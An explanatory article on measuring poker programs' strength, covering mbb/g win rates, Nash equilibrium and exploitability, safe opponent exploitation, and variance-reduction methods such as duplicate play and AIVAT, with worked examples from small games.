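# Testing poker programs against amateurs, professionals and specialists, and how time to adapt affects the result

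## What does a poker program's win rate measure?

Computer poker is a field of artificial intelligence research in which programs play poker against people or one another. Poker interests researchers because players can't see each other's cards, so a good player has to act on incomplete information, bluff some of the time, and judge when somebody else is bluffing. Most well-known tests use heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em (HUNL), in which a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. In this game, the program Claudico finished behind four leading players in 2015, DeepStack beat a group of professionals in 2016, and Libratus beat four of the best two-player specialists in 2017. Pluribus, described in 2019, beat professionals at a table of six.

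Each of these results came with a win rate, the average amount that one side won per hand from the other. A win rate does not grade a poker program the way a chess rating grades a chess player, and explaining why requires a little background on poker and game theory.

### One hand of HUNL

The two players take turns in the dealer position. Before seeing any cards, both must put chips into the pot. The dealer puts in the small blind, and the opponent puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. DeepStack and Libratus both used the format of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, a contest between programs that ran until 2018. Its blinds are 50 and 100 chips, and each player starts each hand with a stack of 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds.

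Each player then gets two private cards. A round of betting follows, and the dealer acts first. Three public cards go face up on the table (the flop), then a fourth (the turn), then a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each step. In these later rounds the non-dealer acts first. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise by matching it and adding more. Calling when there is no bet to match costs nothing and is called checking. If neither player folds, both show their cards, and the player who can make the better five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public ones wins the pot.

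Suppose the dealer raises to 300 chips and the other player calls, making the pot 600. Both check on the flop. On the turn, the non-dealer bets 400 and the dealer folds. The non-dealer takes back the 400 and collects the 600, half of which was their own money. They have won 300 chips, or three big blinds, without showing their cards.

Research matches reset both players to 20,000 chips after each hand. Players call this Doyle's Game, after the professional Doyle Brunson, who publicised it. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) explains that the reset makes every hand an independent sample of the same game. Without it, a player who lost most of their chips would soon be playing a different game, because ten big blinds call for a different strategy from two hundred. An average over all the hands would then mix results from both games.

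Only the chips reset between hands, though. A person who has watched a program for 10,000 hands takes what they noticed into the next one. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reports the statistical significance of Libratus's victory on the condition that hands are treated as independent and identically distributed. Human learning makes that assumption somewhat less accurate.

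### The units

People play the same game for pennies and for thousands of dollars, so a chip total means little by itself. Researchers divide it by the size of the big blind and by the number of hands, and multiply by 1,000 to avoid small decimals:

win rate = 1,000 × chips won ÷ (big blind × hands played)

The win rate is in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g for "milli-big-blinds per game", where a "game" is one hand. Poker players prefer big blinds per 100 hands, or bb/100. Ten mbb/g equals 1 bb/100.

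Libratus, for example, finished 1,766,250 chips ahead after 120,000 hands, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 14.72 chips per hand. With a big blind of 100 chips, the win rate is 0.147 big blinds per hand, which is 147 mbb/g or 14.7 bb/100.

A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/g (75 bb/100). Moravčík and colleagues report that professionals regard 50 mbb/g as a sizable margin, and that a professional should aim to win at least that much from their opponents. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put the win rate of strong professionals at about the same level, around 5 bb/100. They run a public test in which other programs play against GTO Wizard AI, a very strong commercial program. In that test, a player that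 chose its actions at random lost 284.9 bb/100 and one that bet all its chips at every turn lost 380.6, both far more than a player would lose by folding every hand.

The unit is still in use. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave the language model GPT-5.5 a set of written poker rules to work from and measured its win rate against GTO Wizard, a very strong program, at −57 ± 21 mbb per hand. The model lost at about the rate a professional hopes to win from a human opponent.

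The win rate of a player who "always folds" ranged from −250 to −750 mbb/g in tests, depending on the opponent. Such a player normally checks when there is no bet to fold to. If the opponent never bets or raises, the player gives up the small blind in half the hands and reaches a free showdown in the other half, breaking even there on average. The loss is then 250 mbb/g, the figure Moravčík and colleagues list for a test opponent restricted to folding and calling. When allowed to bet, their test opponent won the full 750. GTO Wizard AI won 64.6 bb/100, or 646 mbb/g, probably because it sometimes folded its own small blind before the other player could fold.

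### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

Game theory can describe a strategy without reference to a particular opponent, as a complete plan that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation that could arise. A best response to a strategy is the counter-strategy that wins the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own.

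Rock-paper-scissors is the standard illustration. If the loser of each round pays the winner one coin, the best response to someone who always plays rock is always paper, which wins a coin every round. Always playing paper is also the best response to someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. It then wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average profit of a quarter of a coin per round. Against someone who picks each option a third of the time, no strategy makes a profit on average. Two players who both do this are in equilibrium.

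A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to its best response than an equilibrium strategy loses to its own best response. For the three players just described, it is one coin, a quarter of a coin and zero, respectively.

HUNL is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. If the players alternate positions, an exact equilibrium strategy for a two-player zero-sum game cannot lose on average to any opponent. To see why, suppose two equilibrium players meet and the dealer wins an average of v per hand, which may be negative. The non-dealer then averages −v. In an equilibrium, the non-dealer cannot do better by switching strategies, so an equilibrium dealer averages at least v against any opponent. By the same argument, an equilibrium non-dealer averages at least −v. A player who uses the equilibrium strategy equally often in both positions therefore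 averages at least (v − v) ÷ 2 = 0 per hand.

The guarantee holds only on average, so an equilibrium player can still get bad cards and lose a match. It also applies only to two-player games, which excludes a game like the one Pluribus played. Finally, it requires an exact equilibrium, and programs that play HUNL, which has more than 10^160 decision points, only approximate one. A program with an exploitability of 30 mbb/g could lose up to 30 mbb/g to an opponent who knew its exact weaknesses.

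In rock-paper-scissors, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that in more complex games, such as poker, an opponent can easily choose actions that lose against the equilibrium, and the equilibrium player then wins without looking for a weakness.

### A pair of players or a single strategy

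A strategy's win rate depends on its opponent. The win rate of strategy A against strategy B, written u(A, B), is the average amount A wins per hand from B when they alternate seats. The exploitability of A is the largest average amount per hand that any opponent could win from A, so it depends only on A.

Two players can tie head to head even when one is much more exploitable than the other. Moravčík and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who almost always plays rock, which is easy to exploit but ties on average with an equilibrium player. They also cite two competition poker programs, Act1 and Slumbot, which were within 20 mbb/g of each other head to head, a difference that was not statistically significant. When each played a simple opponent designed to find weaknesses, Act1 came out about 1,300 mbb/g less exploitable. This test gives only a minimum for each program's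 exploitability, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

Provost and colleagues divide poker mistakes in the same way. Some actions lose money even against an equilibrium opponent. Choosing a reasonable action too often or too rarely loses money only once an opponent notices and adjusts. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so a result against it reflects only the first kind of mistake.

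The same language model can look strong or hopeless depending on its opponents. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play HUNL against each other, 20,000 hands per pair, and xAI's Grok 4 won an average of 27.1 bb/100. When Provost and colleagues tested Grok 4 against GTO Wizard AI, it lost 60 bb/100, about as much as a player who folded every hand lost in that test. The two tests also used different stacks and showed the models different amounts of past play, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain a swing of 87 bb/100.

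This makes tests against people useful, because a strong player with time to study a program is, in effect, searching for the best response to it, by hand and with incomplete information. How close they get depends on how good they are at that exact game and how much of the program's play they have seen.

### Why poker has no chess rating

The Elo rating expresses a chess player's strength as a single number. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player i with rating R_i should score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)) on average against a player j with rating R_j, so a lead of 400 points predicts a score of about 91%. After each game, both ratings change according to how far the result differed from the prediction.

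Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, fitted such ratings to records of two-player poker tournaments on the site PokerStars. In ordinary-speed Texas hold'em, a player at the 99th percentile was rated only 122 points above one at the 1st, which predicts that the stronger player wins 66.9% of their matches. In a faster version, where players start with a third of the chips, the prediction fell to 54.4%. Because of luck, nearly all players' ratings fall within a narrow range, and it takes a great many matches to place anyone within it.

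Elo also ignores how many chips a player wins, which is how poker results are measured. In the language-model tournament, Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but ranked third of ten by chips won, because it won so many from the weakest players. A rating based on wins would have ranked it differently. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rate the same kind of models by Elo at chess but use bb/100 for poker.

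A single number also cannot represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, note that such circles appear in records of human chess too, the game for which Elo designed his rating system. But chess has a federation that collects results and publishes ratings, while Lambrecht had to buy his poker records from a commercial vendor.

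### Amateurs, professionals and specialists

Because there is no rating to use, researchers describe a program's human opponents by category. Amateurs play for recreation, while professionals play for income. A specialist is a professional whose main game is the form of poker being tested, which in most of these matches is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em (HUNL).

The last distinction matters because most people don't usually play heads-up. At a table of six, a player pays the two blinds once every six hands, so folding every hand loses 250 mbb/g. Heads-up, it loses 750 mbb/g, which is too much for a player to keep waiting for good cards. Someone may earn a good living at six-player tables but have little practice with the weak hands that HUNL forces everyone to play.

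The evidence for these labels also differs between matches. DeepStack's opponents qualified by describing themselves as professional poker players when they registered, and Brown and Sandholm say these players were not HUNL specialists. Claudico's four opponents each ranked among the world's top ten HUNL players, according to *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015). Pluribus's opponents had each won more than $1 million playing poker, which is good evidence of skill at poker in general.

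The famous matches differ in who played, how many hands they played, and how long the humans had to learn an unfamiliar style. Claudico's specialist opponents played 80,000 hands between them in two weeks, and Libratus's played 120,000 in 20 days. Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against professionals, five at a time. DeepStack's 33 opponents had four weeks, but the organisers asked each to play only 3,000 hands, a tenth of what a Libratus opponent played on average. DeepStack's opponents came from 17 countries and played through an online interface, while Libratus's four opponents studied and planned together throughout their match, as Carnegie Mellon University reported.

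## Why do some opponents lose more than others to the same program?

A program that plays a fixed strategy close to a Nash equilibrium plays the same way against an amateur as against a specialist. If it wins more from the amateur, and the difference isn't luck, the amateur made costlier mistakes. But some of the worst habits in poker cost nothing against an equilibrium strategy, and a betting game small enough to solve by hand shows why.

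### A game with one bet

The pot holds one chip. One player, the bettor, has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. The other player, the caller, always has a hand that beats the worthless one and loses to the unbeatable one. Both players know this, but only the bettor knows which hand was dealt. The bettor can check or bet one chip. After a check, the stronger hand wins the pot. After a bet, the caller can call or fold.

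With the unbeatable hand, the bettor should always bet, which wins one chip if the caller folds and two if the caller calls. With the worthless hand, checking earns nothing, while a bluff wins one chip if the caller folds and loses one if the caller calls. Suppose the bettor bluffs with a fraction b of the worthless hands, and the caller calls a fraction c of the bets. The bettor's average winnings per hand are then

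½(1 + c) + ½b(1 − 2c)

The first term comes from the unbeatable hands and the second comes from the worthless ones. If the bettor bluffs with half the worthless hands, the formula becomes ½ + ½c + ¼ − ½c. The c terms cancel, so the bettor earns 0.75 however often the caller calls.

The caller does equally well by calling or folding. In an average four hands, the bettor bets three times, twice with the unbeatable hand and once as a bluff. A caller who calls all three bets loses one chip twice and wins two chips once (the pot and the bettor's chip), for a total of zero. For other bet sizes, the fraction of worthless hands the bettor should bluff with is bet ÷ (pot + bet), which rises as the bet gets larger.

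The caller has a balanced strategy too. Calling half the bets makes a bluff win as often as it loses, and then the bettor can't gain by bluffing more or less. The bettor's average winnings for the main combinations are:

| | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the bets | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor never bluffs | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Bettor bluffs with half the worthless hands | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
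| Bettor always bluffs | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A bettor who knows that the caller always calls should never bluff, and earns 1.0. If the caller always folds, the bettor should always bluff, and again earns 1.0. Both strategies earn 0.25 more than the equilibrium but risk earning 0.25 less if the caller adapts. A bettor who always bluffs earns only 0.5 once the caller notices, though that may take many hands. Brown and Sandholm make the same point about poker in general, that a competitive player has to bluff but the value of a bluff depends on how often the player does it.

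### Mistakes that cost money and mistakes that don't

A player who always calls or always folds is easy to exploit, but loses nothing extra to a bettor who bluffs with exactly half the worthless hands.

Suppose the caller sometimes holds the unbeatable hand and folds it to a bet. Calling would have won two chips, so folding gives up that amount however often the bettor bluffs. Game theorists call an action dominated if another action does at least as well against every opposing strategy and better against some.

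In *Mistakes in Games*, Ganzfried (2019) looks for dominated actions in Kuhn poker, a game with only a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player can check or bet one chip. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. A player facing a bet can call or fold, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins.

In Kuhn poker, calling with the jack is dominated because the jack never wins. Folding the king is also dominated, as is checking it after the other player has checked, since a bet can only win more. Once both players avoid these errors, betting the queen also becomes a mistake, because a jack will fold and a king will call. Against an equilibrium opponent, a first player who bets the queen wins one chip or loses two, for an average loss of half a chip. Checking it loses only a third of a chip on average, so betting loses a sixth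 of a chip more. But the same bet would win every time against a player who always folds.

Full-sized poker has hardly any dominated actions. In no-limit hold'em, Ganzfried finds only a few at the end of a hand, such as calling with the worst possible cards or folding the best possible ones. Calling with a weak hand might be right against an opponent who bluffs often enough. Ganzfried therefore proposes defining a mistake more broadly, as any action that no Nash equilibrium uses. That definition is the useful one for judging a poker program's results, because an exact equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game profits only from such actions.

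How much this matters is clear from Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*. They wrote seven deliberately flawed Kuhn poker players and calculated exactly how much an equilibrium strategy wins from each, as well as the most that any strategy could win. The figures are chips per hand, averaged over both seats:

| Flawed player | Main habits | Loses to equilibrium | Most it could lose |
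|---|---|---|---|
| Queen bettor | Always bets the queen, never bets the king, sometimes folds the king | 0.166 | 0.217 |
| Folder | Never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Constant bettor | Bets at every chance and calls every bet | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Calling station | Bets only the king, calls with far too many hands | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Jack bettor | Always bets the jack, never bets the king | 0.036 | 0.417 |
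| Maniac | Always bets the jack and king, always calls with the queen | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Nit | Bets and calls only with the king | 0.000 | 0.250 |

The maniac, who bluffs with every jack, and the nit, who never bluffs, both never fold a king, call with a jack or bet a queen. The equilibrium strategy therefore wins nothing from them, although a player who knew their habits could win a quarter of a chip per hand. The queen bettor loses about three-quarters of the most it could lose, even though the equilibrium strategy doesn't adjust to it. The folder could lose almost five times as much as the queen bettor but loses less, because the equilibrium strategy checks too many hands to take full advantage.

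A player's losses to a near-equilibrium program are a poor guide to how much they would lose to an opponent trying to exploit them.

### What a big win over weak players proves

Testing two Kuhn poker programs against the folder can rank them in the wrong order. A program that bets every hand would win one chip per hand from the folder, the most possible, while an equilibrium program would win 0.144. But the program that always bets would lose 0.111 chips per hand to the equilibrium program, and could lose 0.333 to an expert who had worked out that it always bets.

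Against real players, a program tuned to punish typical amateur habits may beat amateurs by more than an equilibrium program does but lose to experts, who don't have those habits and can recognize its strategy. A larger win over weaker players therefore doesn't show that a program is stronger.

Davis (2015) points out that exploitability measures a program's worst-case performance but doesn't account for how likely an opponent is to cause it. Exploitability can therefore correlate poorly with one-on-one results against a variety of opponents. A program with a large weakness can do well in its matches if no opponent finds it.

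Results can also run in a circle. Suppose four players take turns in the two roles of the one-bet game, and their only mistakes are bluffing and calling too much or too little:

| Player | Bluffs with worthless hands | Calls bets | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nit | Never | Never | Calling station |
| Calling station | Never | Always | Maniac |
| Maniac | Always | Always | Bully |
| Bully | Always | Never | Nit |

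The nit beats the calling station by 1.5 chips to 0.5 over two hands, one in each role. As the bettor, the nit never bluffs and the station always calls, so the nit earns 1.0. As the caller, the nit folds to every bet, but the station bets only the unbeatable hand, so the nit still wins the pot half the time and earns 0.5. Every other win in the table is by the same margin. All four players are equally exploitable, and an equilibrium player would break even with each of them.

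If the players' errors are smaller, the circle remains but matters less. If each player bluffed and called 40% or 60% of the time instead of never or always, the winner would take 1.02 chips over two hands rather than 1.5. Errors a fifth of the size make the winning margin 25 times smaller, because the margin depends on one player's error multiplied by the other's.

Researchers have found similar circles in other games. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) compared about 1,000 artificial players in each of several games and found that the circles were most extensive at middling skill and shrank towards the top and bottom. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in real-world chess data. If poker follows this pattern, results among middling players are the least useful for predicting how the winner would do against somebody else.

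The result also depends on how long the human has to study the program. Study can help a player stop making mistakes that the program already profits from, but the program's exploitability limits how much the player can win beyond break-even. In the one-bet game, the caller averages 0.25 against a bettor who bluffs with half the worthless hands, however many hands they have played. Against a bettor who always bluffs, a caller who starts by calling half the time also averages 0.25, but can double that by calling every bet. More study time can therefore do much more damage to a program with large weaknesses than to one close to equilibrium.

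### Exploiting an opponent safely

As a compromise, a program can start with an equilibrium strategy and adapt once it has seen enough of its opponent's habits. Ganzfried and Sandholm describe such a program in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*. It builds a model of the opponent by combining the equilibrium strategy with the opponent's observed action frequencies, then plays a best response to that model, updating both as the match goes on.

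Brown and Sandholm give two reasons against relying on methods that adapt to an opponent's weaknesses. The opponent could change strategy at any moment and exploit the program's departure from equilibrium. Also, outside small games, the methods available in 2019 needed more hands than people do to spot a weakness. Their own program, Pluribus, plays a fixed strategy that does not adjust to its opponents' tendencies.

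A program can sometimes exploit an opponent without taking on risk, though Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that this was impossible. They disproved their own conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), according to Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023). Ganzfried and Sandholm's solution depends on what they call gifts. An opponent gives a gift by playing a strategy that isn't a best response to some equilibrium strategy, for example by folding a hand that can't lose. The program keeps a running total of these gifts. It plays a best response to its model of the opponent only when that response's exploitability is no more than the total, and otherwise returns to equilibrium. Even if the opponent has been setting a trap, the program can expect to lose back only what they gave away.

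Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every choice ties on average with the equilibrium strategy. The one-bet game has none either if the caller's only faults are calling too much or too little. If the caller always calls, the bettor has to risk some of the guaranteed 0.75 to earn more. A caller who also makes outright mistakes does give gifts. Never bluffing has an exploitability of 0.25, so the bettor can safely play one hand that way for every 0.25 received in gifts. Safe exploitation therefore requires an opponent who makes mistakes that an equilibrium strategy already profits from. The program can then risk those profits to exploit mistakes that an equilibrium strategy doesn't profit from.

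Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms require an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for HUNL. Jeary and Turrini adapt them to start from an approximate one. Their version guarantees only that the program will do no worse, on average, than its starting strategy would against a best response to that strategy. This guarantee is weaker than the original, and its value depends on how exploitable the starting strategy is.

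Another approach is to accept a little risk for a good enough return. In a restricted Nash response, the program calculates its strategy as though the opponent will follow the model with probability p and play however they like the rest of the time. Raising p moves the program from equilibrium play towards a best response to the model. The one-bet game has no useful compromise between the two. If the model always calls, the bettor should keep bluffing with half the worthless hands while p is below one half, and stop bluffing entirely once p is above it. This is because each bluff the bettor gives up gains exactly as much against the expected caller as it risks against a hostile one.

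Larger games offer a better trade-off between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested restricted responses in Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two betting rounds. Against one opponent who called far too often, setting p to one half achieved 46% of the gain available from a full best response, with 6% of its exploitability. The full best response to their mildest opponent was the most exploitable strategy in the comparison, at 3.01 chips per hand, because it relied entirely on very small errors.

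Li and Huang's program changes its strategy only when the evidence of an opponent's bad habit is statistically clear. Before using a new strategy, it calculates the strategy's exploitability and rejects anything above a set limit, here 0.15 chips per hand. Against an opponent designed to trap it by playing badly and later switching to the best response, the program lost 0.009 chips per hand overall, while the same program without the limit lost 1.25. This caution also reduced its profit. Across 24 weak opponents, it won an average of 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play by the end of its 800-hand matches, whereas perfect knowledge of each opponent would have gained it 1.169. Against 11 of the 24, its gain was not clearly above zero. Small errors spread over many situations can take around 1,000 observations to confirm, and in 800 hands the program saw only tens for each type of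 situation.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far the program's choices may drift from its starting strategy over a whole session. The program has to decide whether to use part of this allowance now or save it for a better opportunity. In Leduc hold'em it gained 0.0718 per hand against a group of weak opponents, but its result against the opponent that suited it worst fell by 0.0126. It caught 78% of the valuable opportunities that came late in a session, compared with 63% for a version that did not plan ahead.

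The largest gains come from programs that train against weak players beforehand. Murgoci and colleagues trained theirs, AlphaExploitem, against eight flawed Leduc players and copies of itself, and gave it access to earlier hands in the session. It won about 1.10 chips per hand from the eight, while an equilibrium strategy won 0.41 and a best response to each would have averaged about 1.5. It did just as well against 12 flawed players that were not in its training. When the researchers hid the earlier hands, its winnings from both groups fell by about half, so much of its advantage came from adapting. It still lost slightly against an equilibrium opponent.

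The eight training players and the 12 new ones all followed fixed rules and never reacted to AlphaExploitem's play. A human professional would react, and would have far more ways to do so in HUNL than in a game with six cards. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) says that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

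## How many hands does it take to tell who is better?

A weaker poker player can be ahead of a stronger one after thousands of hands. The number of hands needed to tell them apart depends on the difference in skill and on how much results vary from hand to hand.

### The standard error of a win rate

The standard deviation measures how far individual results typically fall from their average. It is the square root of the variance, which is the mean of the squared distances from that average. Because the distances are squared, large pots account for most of the variance. If a player won or lost a full stack of 200 big blinds in one hand out of a hundred, with either result equally likely, and tied the other 99, the variance would be 200² ÷ 100 = 400 and the standard deviation would be 20 big blinds.

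The variances of independent results add up, so the total of n hands with standard deviation σ has a variance of nσ². The win rate is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves σ² ÷ n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured win rate and the true one:

standard error = σ ÷ √n

A measured win rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so a 95% confidence interval extends that far in each direction. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so halving the interval takes four times as many hands. The formula assumes independent hands, which is only roughly true if a human opponent is learning.

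Moravčík and colleagues report that DeepStack beat its 33 professional opponents by 492 ± 220 mbb/g over 44,852 hands, where ± 220 is the 95% interval. The standard error is 220 ÷ 1.96, or about 112 mbb/g. Multiplying it by the square root of 44,852 (about 212) gives a standard deviation of roughly 24,000 mbb, or 24 big blinds, per hand. A professional who hopes to win 50 mbb/g is trying to average 0.05 big blinds per hand, while the result of a single hand typically differs from the average by about 24 big blinds.

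To measure a win rate to within 50 mbb/g, the interval has to shrink by a factor of 220 ÷ 50 = 4.4, which takes 4.4² = 19.4 times as many hands, or about 870,000. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021), a thesis by one of DeepStack's developers, gives an average thinking time per hand of 37.4 seconds for the human and 7.2 for DeepStack. At that pace, 870,000 hands would take one person almost 11,000 hours, or more than five years of 40-hour weeks. Even then, a player with a true advantage of 50 mbb/g would have only an even chance of a statistically significant win. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 1.8 million hands.

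Moravčík and colleagues also report a luck-adjusted result of 486 ± 40 mbb/g from the same 44,852 hands. The same arithmetic gives a standard deviation of about 4.3 big blinds per hand. Reaching an interval of ±50 mbb/g would take only about 29,000 hands (44,852 × (40 ÷ 50)²), which one person could play in nine weeks.

The hands needed to make a 95% interval as narrow as a given margin are:

| Margin (mbb/g) | Counting chips | Adjusting for luck |
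|---|---|---|
| 492 (DeepStack's lead over the professionals) | 9,000 | 300 |
| 91 (the specialists' lead over Claudico) | 262,000 | 8,700 |
| 50 (a good professional's target) | 868,000 | 29,000 |
| 20 | 5.4 million | 179,000 |

DeepStack's overall victory was clear without adjustment, because its win rate of 492 mbb/g was more than four standard errors above zero. The adjustment mattered for results against individual players, because over 3,000 hands, a standard deviation of 24 big blinds per hand gives an interval of about ±850 mbb/g, which is too wide to conclude much about any one player.

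The standard deviation also depends on the players, since some play bigger pots than others. For the 11 people who played 3,000 hands against DeepStack, the intervals imply standard deviations from 16 to 28 big blinds per hand, so the figures in the table are only a guide to other matches. The intervals also account only for luck in the hands played. A different group of 33 professionals might have lost more or less to DeepStack for reasons unrelated to the cards.

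### Playing the same cards twice

The simplest way to reduce luck is duplicate play, in which the players replay each hand with the same cards but swap seats. Suppose a human has a pair of aces, the program has a pair of kings, and both bet all their chips before the flop. The human wins about 82% of the time. In the replay, the program has the aces, the human has the kings, and the public cards are the same. If the betting goes the same way, the two results cancel out.

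A person who played the same hand twice would remember the cards, so organisers use two people in separate rooms. One plays the human side of the original hand, the other plays the human side of the replay, and the organisers add up their results. Schmid notes that the Claudico and Libratus matches both used this method, but that the improvement is modest.

Duplicate play helps more when the two results in a pair offset each other more strongly. The average of a pair has a variance of σ²(1 + ρ) ÷ 2, where σ² is the variance of a single result and ρ is the correlation between the two. For unrelated hands, ρ is zero and duplicate play has no benefit. If ρ were −0.3, the match would need 30% fewer hands.

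Players often bet differently with the same cards, which keeps the correlation weak. Suppose the first human wins 20,000 chips with the aces, but the second folds the kings after losing only 2,000. The human team is 18,000 chips ahead, or 180 big blinds, from one pair of hands. The second human's fold may have been skilful, but good poker strategies choose some actions at random, and duplicate play doesn't remove the luck in those choices.

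### Correcting for lucky cards

Another approach is to estimate how much each card helped or hurt a player and subtract that from the result. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, point out that poker generally has no objectively best move against which to grade a player's decisions, as backgammon and blackjack do. Their method, DIVAT, instead analyses each hand in hindsight, with all the cards visible.

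DIVAT gets its estimates from a strategy that it assumes for every player. A later method, MIVAT, accepts estimates from any source. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, give the correction that MIVAT adds to a player's result for each chance event:

correction = E[u(a)] − u(o)

The value function u estimates how many chips the player will win on average after each possible card or set of cards. Its estimate for the cards that came is u(o), and E[u(a)] is the average of its estimates for all the cards that could have come, weighted by their probabilities. The correction is negative when the player gets good cards and positive when the cards are bad.

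In the all-in hand above, the player with the aces wins 20,000 chips 82% of the time and loses 20,000 the other 18%, for an average profit of 12,800. If the aces win, the correction is 12,800 − 20,000 = −7,200. If they lose, it is 12,800 + 20,000 = 32,800. The corrected result is 12,800 either way, so the player gets credit for going all-in with the better hand but not for the public cards dealt afterwards.

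The average correction is 0.82 × (−7,200) + 0.18 × 32,800 = 0. It is zero for any value function, because the cards are dealt with exactly the probabilities used to calculate E[u(a)], so the average of u(o) over many hands is E[u(a)]. Adding the corrections therefore doesn't change a player's expected win rate, and a player can't improve their expected score by playing in a way that suits the value function.

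A poor value function removes less luck. Suppose it estimates the two outcomes at plus and minus 15,000 chips instead of 20,000. The corrected results are then 14,600 when the aces win and 4,600 when they lose. The average is still 12,800, but the results are 10,000 chips apart, compared with 40,000 without a correction.

*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that earlier work with MIVAT cut the standard deviation by up to 62% in two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, but by only 23% in the no-limit game. A 23% cut reduces the number of hands needed for the same precision by about 41%.

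### Averaging over the hands the program could have held

Researchers who run a poker program can usually find out how likely it was to take each action with every possible hand. They can therefore replace the result of the hand it held with an average over all the hands it could have held, given how it bet. They don't need to know the opponent's strategy, because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way against any of them. They call the hands that the program didn't hold "imaginary observations".

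They can do something similar with actions that end a hand. If the program called a bet but would sometimes have folded, the average can include the result of folding.

For example, suppose the program is the bettor in the one-bet game from the previous section. It bluffs with half its worthless hands, which earns it 0.75 chips per hand on average, and the caller calls half the bets.

When the program bets, it has the unbeatable hand two times in three. If the caller calls, the program wins two chips with the unbeatable hand and loses one with the worthless hand, for an average of ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 1 = 1 chip. If the caller folds, the program wins one chip with either hand. The averaged result of a bet is therefore one chip whether the caller calls or folds, which removes the luck of a bluff succeeding or failing.

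The averages still depend on whether the program bet or checked. It checked only with the worthless hand and then won nothing, so the result is one chip for the three-quarters of hands where it bet and zero for the rest.

### Correcting for the program's own choices

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) combines the two previous methods and also corrects for the program's random choices. If a program bets 75% of the time and checks 25%, its choice is a random event with known probabilities, like the deal of a card. Burch and colleagues therefore correct for it in the same way, again averaging over the hands the program could have held.

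In the one-bet game, a bet is worth one chip on average and a check is worth zero. The expected value before the program acts is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. After a bet, the correction is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and after a check it is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. Every hand then has an adjusted result of exactly 0.75:

| What happened | Probability | Chips won | Corrected for the deal only | Averaged over possible hands | AIVAT |
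|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbeatable hand, bet, fold | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Unbeatable hand, bet, call | 1/4 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Worthless hand, check | 1/4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Worthless hand, bluff, fold | 1/8 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Worthless hand, bluff, call | 1/8 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0 |

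All four methods give the same average, but finding it would take many hands by counting chips and one hand with AIVAT.

In real matches, AIVAT can't remove all the luck, partly because the opponent makes choices too. If the program bluffed with every worthless hand, it would average one chip when the opponent folded and half a chip when the opponent called. AIVAT can't correct for that difference without knowing how often the opponent calls. Against a human, some of the luck in the opponent's decisions therefore stays in the result.

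### How much luck AIVAT removes in practice

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on 100,000 hands of Leduc hold'em, the small game with six cards, and on a million hands of HUNL. These are the standard deviations per hand, in chips:

| Match | Counting chips | MIVAT | MIVAT with averaging | AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, equilibrium strategy against itself | 3.513 | 2.327 | 1.928 | 0.006 |
| Leduc, equilibrium strategy against random calling and raising | 5.761 | 4.412 | 4.295 | 1.437 |
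| HUNL, weak program against itself | 25.962 | 21.293 | 16.073 | 8.095 |
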